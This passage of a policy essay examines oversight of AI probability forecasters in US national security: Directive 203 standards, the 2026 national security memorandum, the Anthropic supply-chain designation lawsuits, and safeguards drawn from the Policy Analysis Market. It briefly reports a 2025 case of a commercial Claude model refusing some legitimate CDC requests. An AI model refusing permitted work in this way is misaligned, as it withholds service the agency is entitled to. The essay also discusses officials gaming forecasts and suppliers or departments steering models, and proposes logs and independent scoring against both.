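The directive's scale labels forecasts of 6% and 19% both as "very unlikely". A ministry that closes an embassy when the risk reaches 10% should keep it open at 6% and close it at 19%, but it can't tell from the label which forecast it has. The scale also has no term for probabilities below 1%. The directive doesn't forbid printing the number next to the word, so agencies could fix the problem without changing the rules.

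Analysts must also describe the quality of their sources, data and methods, including how old the information is and whether somebody may be trying to deceive them. An AI forecaster can list every article it read, which most people could not do, but it is much harder to determine how much each article affected the forecast or what came from the model's training. According to ExecutiveGov, a companion standard covers how analysts should cite open and commercial sources, including AI services. Such a citation identifies the service that produced a number, but readers also need to know whether that service forecasts that sort of question well.

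Another rule requires analysts to say when a major judgement differs from an earlier one and to explain what new information or reasoning changed it. A forecast that moves from 9% to 12% overnight crosses the ministry's threshold, but it may have moved only because the model's output varies slightly between runs, which would leave the analyst with nothing new to cite. Agencies should therefore treat movements smaller than the usual variation as no change.

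The directive also requires analysis to be independent of politics. Analysts who feel pressure to reach a convenient conclusion can complain in confidence to an ombuds office. An official who dislikes an AI forecast of 14% can reword the question, leave out a source or try another model until the answer is 8%, then put only the 8% in the minister's briefing. A human analyst would notice being asked the same question repeatedly and could complain, but an AI forecaster won't. The best protection is to record every run in a log that the official can't delete.

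The biggest gap is that Directive 203 probably doesn't apply when a White House aide or a military planner asks an AI forecaster directly, because it covers the products of intelligence agencies. Until now, anyone who wanted an official estimate generally had to go to an analyst, who had to follow the directive. An agency could close the gap by allowing a machine's probability into a decision paper only if an analyst has reviewed it under the same standards.

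### Government policy on AI

President Trump signed a new policy on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on 5 June 2026. It replaced President Biden's October 2024 memorandum, as Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* explains. The new memorandum directs agencies to adopt the most advanced models quickly and from several suppliers, and states that commanders and agency heads "shall remain responsible and accountable".

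That phrase refers only to the duties in the same paragraph, which concern free speech, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and privacy. The memorandum doesn't say who answers when an AI forecast of an attack is badly wrong. The Electronic Privacy Information Center thinks even the promises on rights are lip service (*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI*, 2026).

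Much depends on the detailed rules, and any safeguard may change because agencies must now bring their own policies into line with the June memorandum. The memorandum gave officials 90 days, until 3 September, to write a governance policy for AI in national security systems, and until 3 October to propose standard methods of testing the AI. Directive 505, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), covers AI that the intelligence agencies build, buy or use. ODNI signed it three days before Biden left office and later amended it to fit Trump's first orders.

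Allied rules leave much of this to each government. NATO members adopted principles in 2021 that include accountability, explainability and traceability, but the principles aren't laws. The European Union's AI Act, as passed in 2024, exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

Congress has focused on weapons and surveillance. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list several bills from 2026, including Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act and a bipartisan House bill on human authority over autonomous weapons. In July the Senate Armed Services Committee approved language that would bar AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but left out a proposal to also bar it from nuclear targeting. A ban on AI making the launch decision would not by itself cover an AI forecast that leads a human to launch.

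Oversight of forecasts will have to come mostly through existing channels. Under Directive 203, ODNI reviews samples of analysis for quality every year and prepares the findings for Congress. Reviewers could also check how well the probabilities matched what happened.

### Who controls the model?

Agencies that use a company's model depend on the company not to change it and on the government not to ban it. Both became legal questions in 2026.

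American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. The Pentagon wanted a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government shut a company out of defence contracts.

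Two courts have since disagreed about the designation. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (27 August 2026) held that it was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism. The court found that Anthropic could not access Claude once it was running on the government's systems, and that the company's restrictions existed only in the contract. The government conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

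On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. According to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national security work. This ruling doesn't cancel the first, which dealt with a separate designation, and the Pentagon can go on removing Claude from its systems.

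On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed the case as open in mid-November (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

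The Pentagon's supporters have a reasonable concern about suppliers that keep control over lawful military uses. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the California judge gave too little weight to the uncertainty this creates. A ministry would not want to discover during a crisis that its forecaster refuses questions about a particular war. Something similar happened on a small scale in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

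In this dispute, though, the contract allowed Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, so neither restriction would have stopped ordinary forecasting. An agency that had built its forecaster on Claude would have lost it over an argument about drones and surveillance. It would also have lost the use of its track record, because two years of scores for one model are little evidence of how well its replacement is calibrated. An agency should run a second supplier's model on the same questions from the start, so that it has a record for that model if it loses the first.

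The June memorandum directs agencies to make sure that no company can disable or materially alter an AI system they depend on without the government's approval. This is sensible for a forecaster, since an unannounced update could move a forecast across a threshold, but it protects only against changes by the company. The memorandum also calls for systems to be "steerable", meaning that people can shape their internal behaviour towards chosen objectives, and a department could use this to steer its forecaster towards its own policy. If the California court was right, the government has also punished a supplier for disagreeing with it in public, and a company whose forecasts kept contradicting a minister might reasonably fear the same treatment. Someone outside the department that uses the forecasts should have to approve any change to the model.

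### Would safeguards have saved PAM?

The Policy Analysis Market (PAM) had designers, a programme manager and an agency director, but no official who needed its prices, so nobody defended it. An AI forecaster should have a named owner who signs for every probability that goes into a decision paper, appears before committees and can switch the system off. With a career at stake, the owner may defend the system for too long, so someone else should score its forecasts.

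PAM had a public website, but DARPA's problem was that the website, its report to Congress and the market's designers gave different accounts of what people would trade. A ministry could instead publish one short statement saying that it uses AI forecasts to help decide when to protect its staff abroad, and that no forecast triggers action by itself. The statement would reveal none of the ministry's forecasting questions, and critics could hold the ministry to it.

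Restricting how a forecast is used works better than banning certain questions. A ban would have kept Arafat's assassination off the sample screen, but it could be dangerous for a security agency, because an ally's bodyguards would want to know that the threat to their king had risen. A ban is also easy to evade, since a question about whether a leader will still be in office on 31 December covers assassination without mentioning it. An agency might allow a forecast of a leader's death to be used for warning the leader, forbid its use for choosing whom to attack, and require a senior official to approve each such question in writing.

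Briefing legislators first would have removed the surprise, but only if the briefing was frank. DARPA described the attack contracts to Congress in May 2003, but in a written report that few senators seem to have noticed. A better briefing would start with the most embarrassing questions, while the agency can still drop them. It would probably not have won over Wyden, who wanted to close the whole office, but John Warner, who arranged the cancellation by telephone, might have asked for changes instead.

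Recording dissent matters more with an AI forecaster than it would have with PAM, where anyone who disagreed could have traded. Directive 203 already requires analysts to bring significant disagreements to their readers' attention. Each analyst should write down a probability before seeing the machine's. This preserves an independent view and makes it harder for analysts to follow the machine's number to protect themselves. Some analysts will resist this, as they have resisted the scoring of official reports.

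The record would also show fairly quickly whether the machine or the analysts were more accurate. Suppose there are 40 independent questions on which the machine gives a probability of 30% and the analysts give 10%. If the machine is right, about 12 of the events should happen, and if the analysts are right, about four. A rule that favors the machine when eight or more happen, and the analysts otherwise, would pick the wrong side only about one time in twenty, whichever side is right. Forty large disagreements can therefore tell us more than hundreds of questions on which everyone roughly agrees. Questions where the government acted on the forecast would have to be left out.

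An inspector outside the agency should be able to see all the scores, because the public cannot check a secret forecaster the way traders and journalists could have checked PAM's prices. The inspector needs the complete log, including withdrawn questions and repeated runs, because an agency that chooses which forecasts to show can make a poor system look good. Judging accuracy on rare attacks may take years, but from the first week the inspector can check whether analysts recorded their own forecasts before seeing the machine's, whether the approvals exist, and whether the number in the minister's briefing matches the one in the log.
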